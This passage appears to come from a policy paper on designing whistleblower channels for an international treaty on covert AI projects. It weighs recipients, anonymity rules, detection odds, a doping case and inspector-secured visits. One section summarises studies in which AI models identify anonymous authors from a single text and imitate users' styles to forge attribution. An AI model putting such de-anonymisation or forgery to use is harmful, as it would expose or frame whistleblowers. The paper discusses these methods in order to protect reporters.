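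Oelrich and Erlebach describe the two better-documented channels in China. One is anonymous accounting reports at listed companies, which leaves out privately held labs, and the other is reports to state prosecutors. Both channels end with the company or the state, so neither would help an insider reporting a state project. There is too little evidence on what individual Chinese labs offer staff who are worried about safety to compare it with the Californian rules.

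| Existing or proposed channel | Outside recipient | Suited to a report about the home state's own project? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal bill (Gitau and colleagues) | Attorney General, regulators, police, Congress | Partly, through Congress |
| California (LawAI) | Attorney General, federal authorities | Poorly; the state could receive a report about a federal project but has little power over one |
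| European Union (European Commission) | AI Office | No; it covers companies |
| China, general law (Oelrich and Erlebach) | State prosecutors | No |

### Four designs for the treaty channel

A treaty could require insiders to approach a **national office first**. This works best when a company or a smuggler is hiding chips from a government that wants to comply. The office knows the local language and law, and it can send police with a warrant, whereas under the 2025 draft the treaty body needs the Executive Council's consensus for a short-notice inspection. Reporting to the office is also not disloyal to one's country. But if the state runs the project, the insider must report the violation to the violator before she can tell anyone else, which gives the state time to move the hardware and find out who reported it.

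Placing a national office under a court or the legislature could make it more independent. That might work in the United States, but in China the Communist Party leads the courts, the prosecutors and the legislature as well as the government, so there may be no separate institution to house it.

**Direct access to the treaty body** is most useful where the national office is weakest, as in a covert state project, because the treaty body, unlike the national office, has a duty to the other parties. Its disadvantages are its distance from the people reporting, the risk that they appear to be spying for a rival, and the effort of sorting good reports from bad. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. A treaty body would probably receive far fewer, but each false one could do more damage, because an intelligence service might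 plant a story to get inspectors into a rival's lab.

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to punishment. If they often do, organisations have less reason to obey the rules, since they may be punished anyway. The treaty body could therefore accept reports freely and check each against power use, chip records or a second witness before asking for an inspection.

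An office in a **neutral third state** would suit an insider who thinks that both her own government and its rival have people inside the treaty body. The third state could check her account, pass on the technical content and keep everything else under its own law. It could also give her somewhere to live. One of Beri and Baker's 30 cases is Christoph Meili, a guard at the Union Bank of Switzerland who received death threats after exposing the bank and found refuge in the United States. His case shows the value of a second country, but also that a state known for neutrality may not be neutral about its own industries.

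Finding a state that Washington and Beijing both trust, and that neither can pressure, is difficult. A small country that depends on American chips or Chinese trade might give in to a private demand for a reporter's file. It would also have no right to inspect anything, so it could only try to persuade the treaty body to act.

The remaining design has **several entry points into one system**. An insider could approach the national office, a resident inspector, the treaty body or a third state, and each would enter her report in the same record, so she would not need to start again after a refusal. This suits a workforce whose preferences a designer can't predict. It also fits Beri and Baker's cases, in which insiders moved from one recipient to another.

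Europe has several entry points for reports but less of a single system behind them. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists separate tools for the public, for companies that build on someone else's model and for whistleblowers, alongside national authorities. The right one depends on the type of AI system and the rule in question, and a frightened technician without a lawyer may choose wrongly. A treaty system should accept a report at any entry point and send it to the right body itself.

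### The chance of at least one report

The choice of design matters mainly because each design excludes a different number of people. Suppose 200 people know of a breach and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If half of them will not use the only available channel, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If all 200 will use it but each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%.

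A treaty body might want a second person to confirm a report before it asks for an inspection, so the table also shows the chance of receiving two or more reports. It also includes a case in which people's choices are linked.

| Situation | At least one report in a year | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 1% each | 87% | 60% |
| Half will not use the only channel | 63% | 26% |
| 200 people, 0.1% each | 18% | 2% |
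| Even odds that fear silences everyone; otherwise 2% each | 49% | 46% |

The 1% is an assumption, and no survey comes close to measuring the true figure, so the comparisons are more useful than the absolute percentages. Losing half of the potential reporters lowers the chance that the body receives enough reports by 24 percentage points if it needs one report and by 34 if it needs two.

The last row has the same average chance per person as the first, since half of 2% is 1%, but one shared fear now affects everyone's decision, for example after the state has jailed a colleague. In a bad year nobody reports, and in a good year the extra willingness adds little because one report would have been enough. The chance of silence, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is a convex function of *p*, so averaging it over good and bad conditions always gives a higher chance of silence than calculating it from the average *p*.

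Shared fear also limits the benefit of time. If decisions are independent from year to year, the 87% rises to more than 99% over three years, and the 18% rises to 45%. If the same fear lasts throughout, the last row never rises above 50%, however many people know and however long the project runs. In that case, it helps to have a recipient whom people can reach safely even in a bad year, such as a lawyer abroad whom they can contact on holiday.

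Several entry points should therefore raise detection by including more people and by making it less likely that one threat silences them all. But a bad entry point can do harm. Suppose that 80 of the 200 prefer the national office and 120 prefer the treaty body, again with a 1% chance each of reporting. If the state is honest, reports to either body count, and the chance of at least one is 87%. If the state runs the project and its office suppresses reports, only those from the 120 count, and the chance falls to 70%. That is no better than having no national office, and there is also a 55% chance that at least one person has exposed herself by reporting to the violator.

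The remedy is to run the national office's web form and telephone line on the treaty body's equipment, so that the treaty body receives each report first and sends the national office a copy only when that is safe. A determined state could still block these channels or set up fake ones, and it could easily intercept anyone who reported in person. So wherever the treaty body advertises the national office, it should clearly tell people who suspect the government to report elsewhere.

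### A report that went back to the accused

In one doping case, a report reached the right organisation but was then passed on to the wrong one. In December 2012 Darya Pishchalnikova, a Russian discus thrower who had won a silver medal in London that summer, emailed the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees drug testing in international sport. She offered to cooperate and wrote that Russian sports and anti-doping officials had directed her to take banned drugs, that doping in Russia was systematic, and that the head of the Moscow laboratory was swapping athletes' urine samples.

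The *New York Times* described what followed in a June 2016 investigation, which Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, republished. A WADA lawyer sent the email to three senior officials and called the accusations "relatively precise". WADA opened no inquiry and, according to the investigation, sent the email to Russian sports officials, the people she had accused. Ian Austen, one of the reporters, told The World (2016), an American radio programme, that the agency had in effect "snitched on her". The Moscow Times (2016) wrote only that WADA had "allegedly" forwarded the message. Four months after she wrote, the Russian athletics federation banned her for ten years.

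WADA disputes one step of this account. It told the Sports Integrity Initiative, a sports news site, that it had followed protocol by forwarding her concerns to the IAAF, the world governing body for athletics, and that the IAAF had passed them to the Russian federation. The email itself is not in doubt, because investigators later published it among 1,166 documents as evidence of Russian doping. In both versions, the accused federation ended up with her allegations.

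It is less certain that the ban was a punishment for writing. She had served an earlier suspension, from 2008, for manipulating urine samples, and the new ban was formally for a doping offence. The ten-year ban was due to expire on 1 November 2022, which implies that it started about a month before her email. A case against her may already have been under way, and may have been one reason she wrote. The *Mail on Sunday* alleged that the sports minister, Vitaly Mutko, threatened her with a life ban unless she withdrew her evidence, but the Sports Integrity Initiative found it odd that she would retract in return for such a long ban. Her case does show that the people she accused could read her accusations while they still had power over her career.

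WADA's version is more worrying for a treaty designer, because nobody in it had to break a rule. Each organisation passed the report to the next responsible body, and the last one was the body accused in the report. She might not have been protected even if the report had stopped at the IAAF. In an unrelated case, the IAAF Ethics Commission (2016) found that Valentin Balakhnichev, who had been both president of the Russian federation and treasurer of the IAAF, had breached its code over the suppression of a marathon runner's doping violations.

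WADA's defence was that it had no power to investigate until a new code took effect in 2015. The Sports Integrity Initiative disputes this, noting that the 2009 code already required WADA to help with inquiries and that the agency had investigated the cyclist Lance Armstrong. WADA had hired an investigator, Jack Robertson, in 2011. Whichever side is right, officials who doubted their own authority had a reason to pass the problem on. The Coalition Technical Body could easily be in the same position if it had to wait for the Executive Council's consensus before checking a report.

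WADA's governing structure would look familiar too, since representatives of governments and of the Olympic movement made its decisions, and both had reasons to avoid a scandal. Another Russian, the anti-doping official Vitaly Stepanov, began informing WADA in 2010 and says he sent it about 200 emails. The agency acted only after Robertson, according to several people there, leaked the case to a German journalist, whose documentary aired in December 2014. Within days WADA commissioned an independent inquiry, which accused Russia of widespread doping with government support. The case is an argument for protecting insiders who go public after the treaty body has failed to act, a protection the American bill does not provide.

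A few rules would have kept Pishchalnikova's email out of Russian hands in either version of events. Before forwarding anything, the recipient would have to check whether the next body is accused, answers to the accused or shares officers with them. It would need her consent to send her words on, and the authority to start checking the claim itself, so that it had an option besides forwarding. A committee without members from the accused state could decide the difficult cases.

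Paragraph 4 of Article X in the 2025 draft would prevent all of this, because it obliges the treaty body to forward insiders' reports to Washington and Beijing. The drafters could exempt these reports and let the treaty body share its conclusions once inspectors are ready to act.

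## Choosing the rules on identity

Besides adopting stricter rules on forwarding, WADA could have protected Darya Pishchalnikova by removing her name before passing her email on, or by letting her report anonymously. After deciding who receives reports, a designer has to decide what those recipients may know about the people who send them.

### Four ways to handle a name

| Rule | Who knows her name | What it protects her against | What it costs the investigator |
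|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Everyone who reads the report | Nothing directly; she relies on laws against retaliation | Very little; investigators can check her job, interview her and call her as a witness |
| Confidential | A few people at the receiving body | Her employer and government, unless someone leaks | Secure storage, and rewriting her evidence before using it |
| Anonymous with two-way contact | Nobody | Leaks and corrupt officials as well | Slow exchanges, no easy check on her credentials, and the risk that she stops replying |
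| Anonymous through a lawyer | Her lawyer | Leaks at the receiving body | Questions and answers that pass through a third person, and the lawyer's fees |

Named reporting is easiest for the investigator, and it may suit someone reporting a smuggler to a government that wants to comply. Only 13% of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases sought anonymity, but this probably understates the share among all whistleblowers, because people who stay anonymous rarely become famous.

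Some of the people at a treaty body who can open a confidential reporter's file, including system administrators, may be nationals of her home state or its rival.

Young (2015), in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, designed a channel through which investigators can question an anonymous reporter. The reporter connects through Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide where it comes from. The system gives her a random passphrase when she submits her report, and she later uses it to log in, read the investigators' questions and answer them.

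The system strips hidden data, such as an author's name, from the documents a reporter uploads, and it deletes messages after a set time. Investigators do not ask for a reply at a particular hour, so she can write when she feels safest. Young also rules out fingerprints and security tokens for reporters, since either would identify them.

This design leaves the treaty body with no name to leak, but it does little to protect an insider who is closely watched. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that tools like Tor were not designed for people who may be under video surveillance or using tampered computers.

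A lawyer can confirm that the reporter works where she says she does, remove details that would expose her and pass on questions. But the state can pressure the lawyer. Chinese law lifts a lawyer's duty of secrecy when a client is committing a crime against national security. In the United States, an insider who gives classified details to a lawyer without a security clearance may be breaking the law. If the report is about the home state's own project, the lawyer should therefore live in another country.

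### Anonymity and willingness to report

In *An examination of anonymous and non-anonymous fraud reporting channels* (2012), Kaplan, Pany and colleagues told participants what had happened after an earlier employee reported wrongdoing by name, then measured the participants' own willingness to report a fraud. If the earlier reporter had suffered retaliation, or the wrongdoer had gone unpunished, participants were less willing to report by name but no less willing to report anonymously. If neither had happened, their willingness did not differ between the two channels.

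This matters because shared fear limited detection in the calculations on who receives reports. A state that jails one named reporter may frighten others out of giving their names without stopping anonymous reports. But the experiment measured only intentions, and a security service can make people doubt that any channel is anonymous.

### Whether investigators believe an anonymous report

Researchers have long expected investigators to trust anonymous reports less, because they cannot judge an unidentified reporter's motives or position. Young tested this on 301 people, mainly compliance and accounting professionals. They read an online exchange between an investigator and an employee of a fictitious glass company, whose chief executive wanted to backdate about $2 million of sales. The report carried the name Bob Jenkins for half of the groups and was anonymous for the rest. The exchanges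 also varied in how much the employee disclosed and whether he replied when the investigator asked for more.

Participants rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100. Anonymous reports scored 6.5 points lower on average (72.3 against 78.8), or about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Young writes that they scored over 32 percentage points lower, but that figure is the sum of the gaps between five pairs of groups.

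His group averages also show how the gap changed when the employee replied:

| Employee's behaviour | Anonymous | Named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent one message and never replied | 68.7 | 79.4 | 10.7 |
| Replied at least once | 74.7 | 78.4 | 3.7 |

Replying seems to remove about two-thirds of the credibility gap. The least credible employee was the anonymous one who gave half the details and then went silent (64.7). An anonymous employee who gave half the details but replied that he could not say more scored 71.9.

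Young concludes that two-way contact can make an anonymous reporter "equally credible", but his data don't establish this. Anonymous employees who supplied the missing details when asked scored 5.6 points lower than named ones who sent a single message, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.112). But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point in favour of the anonymous group to 13 points against it, so a gap as large as the overall average could still exist. The narrowing in the table is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in 14.

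The published version of the experiment, *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020), describes the result more carefully. Anonymous reporters were seen as less credible than identified ones when contact was one-way, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when contact was two-way.

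Credibility had little effect on how much participants spent. They could spend up to $100,000 on an investigation, and they allocated about $60,400 to investigate anonymous reports and $60,900 to investigate named ones. Young suggests that all the participants may have thought this particular fraud worth investigating. A treaty inspector who expects a rival's intelligence service to plant false reports would probably discount an anonymous report more heavily than these accountants did.

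### What different countries require

Unlike an anonymous hotline, South Korea's whistleblower act of 2011 originally required reporters to identify themselves. An early text, UNODC's *Republic of Korea Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers*, requires a reporter's name, resident registration number, address and contact details. In October 2018 the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which administers the act, added an exception that lets a lawyer file the report with only the lawyer's name on it. Since 2019, the Commission has kept a panel of lawyers whom insiders can use free of charge, according to the Korean newspaper Asia Economy.

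The current act's term for this is "Non-Real Name Reports by Proxy" (Anti-Corruption & Civil Rights Commission, 2024). The lawyer also gives the Commission the reporter's details under seal, and the Commission may not open them without the reporter's consent. The reporter can therefore prove later that the report was hers if she needs protection or wants to claim a reward.

The lawyer route has spread since then. Asia Economy's *Corruption Acts Can Also Be Reported by Lawyers Like Public Interest Reports* (2021) covers a parliamentary committee's approval of a bill that would extend it to corruption reports. By July 2026, a senior Commission official had told Farzan (2026), in an interview for *Heard About Korea's 'No Name, No Fear' System?*, that the route was available for corruption. Some employers use their own version. Choi, also writing for Asia Economy, reports that Grand Korea Leisure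 appointed an outside lawyer to advise its staff and pass their reports to the company's audit office.

Korea also makes it a crime to reveal a whistleblower's identity without consent, punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about $36,000). IAACA's *Whistleblower Protection Practice in the Republic of Korea* (2025) describes a compliance officer at an asset management company who reported her chief executive to the financial regulator. The chief executive revealed her identity to staff and to his successor, and the Commission referred him to prosecutors. The penalty may deter others, but her colleagues already knew who she was by the time he was referred.

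In April 2026 Korea went further for crimes by senior officials. The Corruption Investigation Office, which investigates these crimes, opened a centre where, it says, insiders can stay anonymous from the first report to the final handling. The office's draft rules from February include a system for asking anonymous reporters for more information. This is close to what a treaty channel needs because the accused are part of the state, although the state also runs the centre.

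The Korean students showed a stronger preference for anonymity in 2006, but five years later lawmakers required reporters to give their names. Later exceptions bring the rules closer to that preference, but officials justify them by the danger of exposure. In its 2023 commentary on the act, the Commission admits that many people still regard reporters as "traitors". The Korean case is therefore at least as consistent with fear of exposure as with a cultural preference for anonymity.

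China officially prefers signed complaints. Rules that the Communist Party issued in January 2020 for its discipline inspectors and the state supervision commissions encourage people to use their real names. Inspectors must handle signed complaints first and tell the sender the outcome. They must accept unsigned complaints within their remit, and they need authorisation to check handwriting or internet addresses to identify the sender. A commission at city level or above can authorise this if it suspects a malicious false accusation, and an insider who accuses the state should expect the state to call her report malicious.

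These official rules reward people for signing, so a high share of signed complaints in China would not show that Chinese people prefer to give their names. Separate rules cover the anonymous reports about accounting at listed companies.

European limits on anonymity came from data-protection law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American listed companies set up anonymous channels for reports about accounting, and their European subsidiaries followed. In May 2005 the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, refused to authorise hotlines at McDonald's France and at a subsidiary of the American battery maker Exide. It feared organised denunciation at work and thought the accused would have too little chance to defend themselves. Later that year it accepted hotlines for matters such as accounting and corruption, as long as companies did not encourage anonymity. In 2006 the EU's data-protection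 authorities jointly took a similar position, treating confidential reporting as the norm and anonymous reporting as an exception. In 2007 the Spanish authority advised companies to accept only reports from people who gave their names.

Those limits have since loosened. A 2018 Spanish law allowed anonymous internal reports. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires confidential channels but lets each member state decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports. It also protects anonymous reporters who are later identified, as French law now does. Under Germany's 2023 act, reporting offices should process anonymous reports, but employers do not have to provide a channel for them.

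The French refusals reflected a regulator's reading of the law, so they tell us little about what French employees wanted. The concern behind them has some merit. Young cites the philosopher Frederick Elliston's argument that people accused of wrongdoing should be able to confront their accuser. Under a treaty, the accused is usually a state, which can defend itself by letting inspectors into a building. The argument is stronger when a report accuses a named engineer, who could lose her career if the report is false.

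The clearest evidence of popular preference comes from a survey of workers by Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency, although fear lay behind much of the demand for anonymity there too. In guidance from 2021, the Japanese government tells companies that must run a reporting system to accept unsigned reports, so the official rule now matches the preference workers expressed in the survey.

| Country | Official rule | Evidence on popular preference |
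|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Name by default; lawyer route since 2018; anonymous centre for crimes by senior officials since 2026 | One student survey, leaning towards anonymity |
| China | Party inspectors accept unsigned complaints but give signed ones priority | None that separates preference from the rule |
| France | Regulator blocked anonymous hotlines in 2005, then allowed them within limits; the law now protects anonymous reporters | Little |
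| Japan | Guidance tells larger employers to accept unsigned reports | Worker survey, leaning strongly towards anonymity |

None of these rules is a reliable guide to what insiders would choose when reporting to a treaty body. A Chinese researcher who has always signed her complaints at home, because signed ones get an answer, might want anonymity when writing to foreigners about her own government.

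### How an unsigned report reveals its author

Suppose 400 people know of a project, and an unsigned report mentions a meeting that one in ten of them attended and a document that one in four saw. If attending the meeting was unrelated to seeing the document, about 10 people (400 × 1/10 × 1/4) fit both clues. Another unrelated detail known to one in ten would leave about one suspect.

In practice the clues overlap. If everyone at the meeting received the document, 40 people would fit, but if few of them did, the number could be well under 10. The reporter cannot easily estimate the number because she does not know who else saw what. The state does not need to be certain who reported. If ten people fit, it can interrogate all of them or quietly move them off the project.

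Writing style can narrow the list further. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave AI models one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who had written it. One collection held 15,136 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them.

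AI labs recruit from these reviewers' profession. The model succeeded mainly with people whose writing it had probably seen in training. It identified the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and for none by people it rated as unknown. A technician who has published nothing is therefore much safer from this method than a well-known researcher. But an employer would have a list of suspects and years of their emails, neither of which Desai and colleagues gave the models.

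Rewriting a report only partly hides who wrote it. When an AI model rephrased a set of private peer reviews to disguise their authors' style, the success rate in two other tests, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fell from about 41% to 15%, but clues in the content survived. An insider who pastes her report into a commercial AI service to disguise it may leave a record there, so the treaty body should do the rewriting. A form with fixed questions and short answers would also help, since Desai and colleagues found longer texts easier to attribute.

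The treaty body's response to a report can also expose the whistleblower. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) considers an auditor who keeps every report secret but then audits the organisation concerned. The organisation sees the audit, and if few employees had the information, it can guess who reported.

Their remedy is to add randomness to the choice of audit target. They measure protection with a number, δ (delta). Seeing the audits can raise the organisation's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists by at most δ/2, whatever it believed beforehand. With δ = 0.1, an organisation that starts at 50% can reach at most 55%.

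This protection makes audits less responsive to reports. One simple scheme follows the reports some of the time and otherwise picks a target at random. Richter and Kusner prove that it can beat purely random auditing by at most δ. With 20 sites and δ = 0.1, it would choose the most-reported site at most 15% of the time, compared with 5% under random auditing. A better scheme adds random noise to each site's running count of reports and audits the site with the highest total. It works well once one site has many more reports than the others.

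If a treaty body receives a single report about a hidden cluster, then by the definition of δ that report can raise the chance of inspecting the site by at most δ, which is ten percentage points in this example. Any scheme that hides a single report this thoroughly also gives it little influence over whether the site is inspected.

Routine inspections offer weaker protection but let inspectors act on a report. Suppose the home state thinks there is a 2% chance that someone has reported a given site. If inspectors visit only after a report, the state can infer from a visit that someone reported the site. If they also visit 10% of the other sites at random over the same period, a visit raises the state's estimate only to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or 17%. The short-notice inspections in the 2025 draft would be rare, so they would stand out unless random visits were also common.

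### Planted tips

Anonymity also protects intelligence services, which might plant false reports to get inspectors into a rival's lab, waste the inspectors' time or discredit the channel.

Suppose only 5% of anonymous tips are true and the rest are planted. Suppose also that 60% of true tips and 5% of planted ones contain detail that inspectors can check, such as the location of a new power line. Of 2,000 tips, 60 of the 100 true ones and 95 of the 1,900 planted ones would contain such detail. A detailed tip would then have a 39% chance of being true (60 ÷ 155), and a tip without checkable detail about a 2% chance.

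So checkable detail raises the probability that a tip is true from 5% to 39%. That is enough to justify checking satellite images and chip records, but perhaps not a confrontation over an inspection. The result depends on how good the forgers are. If 30% of planted tips contained checkable detail, a detailed tip would be true only about 10% of the time.

Two-way contact lets investigators run a second test by asking something that an insider should know and that they can verify, such as which contractor installed the cooling. If 60% of the true reporters and 5% of the planters answer correctly, 36 of the 60 true tips and about 5 of the 95 planted ones pass, and the probability that a tip is true rises to 88%. This assumes that the second answer is independent of the first detail. A service with its own source inside the lab could pass both tests.

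The details that convince an inspector also narrow the list of suspects. If a report mentions a meeting and a document that only ten people knew about, and the report reaches the home state, the state has ten suspects. In a two-way exchange, the reporter can make a general claim first and give specific facts only when investigators ask. They can ask about things that many people know, such as deliveries or power use, and keep her answers out of any request for an inspection.

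Knowing a reporter's name would help investigators confirm that she exists and has the job she describes, but it would not prove her report true, because a real employee can be ordered to send a false one. Writing style doesn't prove authorship either. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users from their usernames alone. Among 166 accounts that the model knew well and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the target in 45% of cases. A state could therefore plant a report that seems to come from an innocent engineer it wants to discredit.

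### A default, and who may learn the name

A reporter can give her name later but cannot take it back. This favours starting every report as an anonymous two-way exchange and inviting her to move to confidential reporting once she trusts the people answering. In Young's experiment, anonymous reporters who replied lost only a few points of credibility, so the drawback of starting this way looks small. The European approach of confidential reporting by default gives the accused more protection, but an insider with a hostile government would have to trust strangers with her name from the start.

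The 2025 draft has no rule on who may see a reporter's name. Limiting access to two or three officers, none of them from the accused state, would make a leak traceable. Young recommends that investigators work in teams of at least three and that the system decrypt a report only when all of them have logged in, so that one corrupt officer could not read it alone. A sealed record like Korea's would let a reporter claim asylum or protection later without anyone opening her file in the meantime.

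Korea's prison sentences would be harder to copy. Staff of international organisations usually have immunity from national courts for their official acts, so the treaty would need to waive it for anyone who leaks a name. The treaty could also adopt a version of China's ban on tracing unsigned complaints, without the exception for supposedly malicious ones. Governments would probably ignore the ban to protect a covert project, but inspectors who caught one trying to trace a complaint could cite a clear breach.

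### Visits to a building that inspectors control

All of these rules assume that an insider can make contact. If surveillance prevents this, Baker and colleagues propose that the insider talk to inspectors in person, in a building that the inspectors physically secure, perhaps a small office near the lab.

If a reporter went there on her own initiative, the visit would give her away. The agreement would therefore require the organisation to send its relevant employees regularly, whether or not they had anything to say. If only three of 400 employees chose to go, the state would have three suspects, but if all 400 had to go, the state would learn nothing from the list of visitors, because the reporter would have gone anyway. Baker and colleagues add that every visit should last equally long, since a reporter would otherwise stay longer than the others. The standard visit must then be long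 enough for someone to tell a complicated story.

The visits would also reach people who have seen a violation without knowing it. Inspectors could ask an employee to read the parts of her employer's declarations that concern her own work and tell them whether they are accurate. Baker and colleagues suggest that she read them on a computer that representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen. This would keep the declarations secret from the inspectors and the employee's reading private from her employer.

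Both sides could also agree in advance on which questions inspectors may ask, to stop inspectors from extracting trade secrets. But if the employer then debriefs its staff to check that inspectors kept to the list, it could use the debriefing to intimidate staff.

The scheme looks manageable for the staff behind a single model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. It is harder to apply to large companies in the supply chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, each have around 100,000 employees, and Baker and colleagues think sending all of them may be impractical.

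Arranging the visits would be a bigger problem than the working time they take. If each employee made a one-hour visit once a year, including a half-hour interview, the visits would use 100,000 hours, or about 50 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours each. That is 0.05% of the company's working time. Spread over 250 working days, there would be 400 visits a day, enough to fill 25 interview rooms for eight hours. Visits every three months would quadruple these figures. The figures are for one company and assume that everyone works near the office. AWS has data centres in many countries, and each country would need a secure building, inspectors who speak the language and the government's permission.

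Baker and colleagues therefore suggest sending mainly the most relevant employees and leaving the others, whom the state probably watches less closely, to use Tor or similar tools. Sending fewer people saves resources but reduces coverage, and someone has to decide who is relevant. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the list against publications and social media, test whether visitors know what their job requires, and compare the size of the group with what is normal for the work. If an organisation sent impostors, each of them could also report the deception.

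A rota would also lower the cost, but it would delay reports. If a tenth of the staff visited each month, a reporter would wait about five months on average for her turn. If three people were willing to report, the first of them would wait about two and a half months on average. A secret training run could be well advanced by then.

The visits reach only people on a list. A state that hides a project will not send its researchers, and the inspectors will not know to ask for them. The people most likely to expose the project through the visits are employees of declared companies who have dealt with it from outside, such as chip suppliers, electricians, builders and procurement staff. This is a reason to include some of them in the visits, even if most of their colleagues never go.

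## Adapting the channel to each country and testing whether it is used

Some features of a treaty channel have to be local. A compulsory visit to an inspector's office could follow the same script in California and in Hangzhou, but the leaflet telling staff about it would have to differ. The treaty should list these local features, because a state that wants a weaker channel can present almost any change as an adaptation to its culture.

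### What to vary and what to keep common

Wording is the easiest part of a channel to adapt. Maslen (2023), in *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, recommends fitting reporting systems to the language, culture, gender and working conditions of staff. She suggests positive terms such as "speaking up" and "integrity" in place of "blowing the whistle" and "non-compliance". A translator would need particular care in South Korea, where officials admit that many people regard whistleblowers as traitors. There is little evidence that campaigns using such wording work. A British regulator ran one in 2021 and had published no results when Maslen wrote.

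Scher suggests that world leaders publicly call taking part in a covert project a serious offence, even if a superior orders it, but in some countries a scientific academy might be more persuasive than a president. A moral appeal would probably work in many countries, since Beri and Baker found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied had partly or wholly moral motives.

Maslen sees trade unions as useful intermediaries that can advise staff or take over a report. This could work in Denmark, but in China all legal unions belong to a federation led by the Communist Party, so a foreign lawyer or a professional society would be safer.

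| Feature | Vary by country? |
|---|---|
| Language, wording, publicity and training | Yes |
| Order in which the form lists the options | Yes |
| Intermediaries, such as unions, lawyers or professional societies | Yes, if the treaty body approves them |
| The options themselves | No |
| Who may read a report | No |
| Protection from retaliation | No, although a state may offer more |
| Standard for acting on a report | No |

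The last row matters because a small difference in the standard has a large effect. In the 200-insider example, the treaty body was 87% likely to receive at least one report in a year but only 60% likely to receive at least two. If inspectors required only one report from one country but two from another, the second country could hide a project much more easily.

### One European law in 27 countries

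The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is the closest thing to a trial of common rules in many countries. It sets minimum standards and leaves each government to write them into national law. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) summarises three evaluations of the results. All 27 member states now have such a law, and fewer than half did before. But when one evaluation scored the laws against 20 best-practice standards, the scores ranged from 10 to 18, with an average of 14.2. The laws were strong on defining whom they protect and weak on the remedies that decide whether a whistleblower recovers her losses. Penalties for breaking the laws ranged from €15 to €1 million.

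The directive encourages people to report internally first but lets them go straight to an outside authority. In July 2024 the European Commission found that member states had put conditions on that freedom, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*. The network's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* adds that some countries protect people from retaliation only if they first tell the institution where the wrongdoing occurred. Under a treaty on covert state projects, that rule would protect insiders only if they first reported to the institution violating the treaty.

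People can also lose legal protection by reporting to the wrong recipient. The Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities (NEIWA) surveyed its members for *Results of the Working group on Whistleblower's reports* (2025). In 11 of 21 countries, members said that the law does not protect someone who reports outside the prescribed channels. A frightened contractor may not know which channels are prescribed, so a treaty should protect her whichever recipient she chooses.

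One of the evaluations found that the directive seems to work in Luxembourg. In interviews by the VoiceGuard project, 80% of respondents there felt that the recipient had handled their report professionally, and 60% felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. Nowers takes this as a sign that local cultural resistance explains the failures elsewhere. But the project interviewed only 16 whistleblowers across the six countries, so Luxembourg's percentages may represent four and three people out of five. Better-run authorities would also explain Luxembourg's results as well as culture would.

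The evaluations provide more evidence about laws than about whether people use reporting channels. The *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026), by the EU advisory committee EESC, drew on 84 organisations in five countries, not on a sample of employees. Transparency International's *Whistleblowing authorities in Europe* finds that no country's institutions do everything such laws need, including collecting data.

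The European Commission can also take member states to court to enforce the directive. Only four member states met the deadline for passing their laws, and the Commission opened proceedings against 24. A treaty would have no such enforcer against the United States or China, so their versions of a loosely worded rule would probably differ more than the European ones do.

### Would rival states call local versions biased?

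A government could complain that the reporting form discourages its rival's citizens more than its own. If the American version opened with a warning about false reports and the Chinese version with a promise of asylum, Beijing's complaint would be fair.

But identical pages would not make the channel equally effective in both countries. Lee and colleagues gave American and German accountants the same promise of legal protection, and it influenced the Americans more. A common form could therefore expose one state's secrets more than the other's. Still, governments can check whether two forms match, but nobody can measure how likely each country's insiders are to report a secret project. So the complaint about uneven rules would carry political weight even if the local versions made detection more equal.

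The treaty can address most of this concern by offering the same options everywhere and varying only their order and presentation. An insider in Shanghai could switch to the American version and find the same recipients, identity rules and protections. The treaty body could publish every version in advance, and either side could object to a sentence or ask to have it added to its own version. The order might still bias choices, because people tend to pick the first option on a list. The survey described below could measure this effect.

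### "Local culture" as a reason to control the channel

A state might instead argue that its people dislike reporting to outsiders and that all reports should go through its own office. It could cite Park and colleagues, who found that students in all three countries preferred internal reporting.

Those students were judging a report to an employer, not to a government office. Even if people did prefer the national office, that would justify offering it but not closing the other routes. Most people would use the office anyway, so the state would lose very little by keeping the alternatives open. It would gain from closing them mainly if it wanted to stop the people who would have used them.

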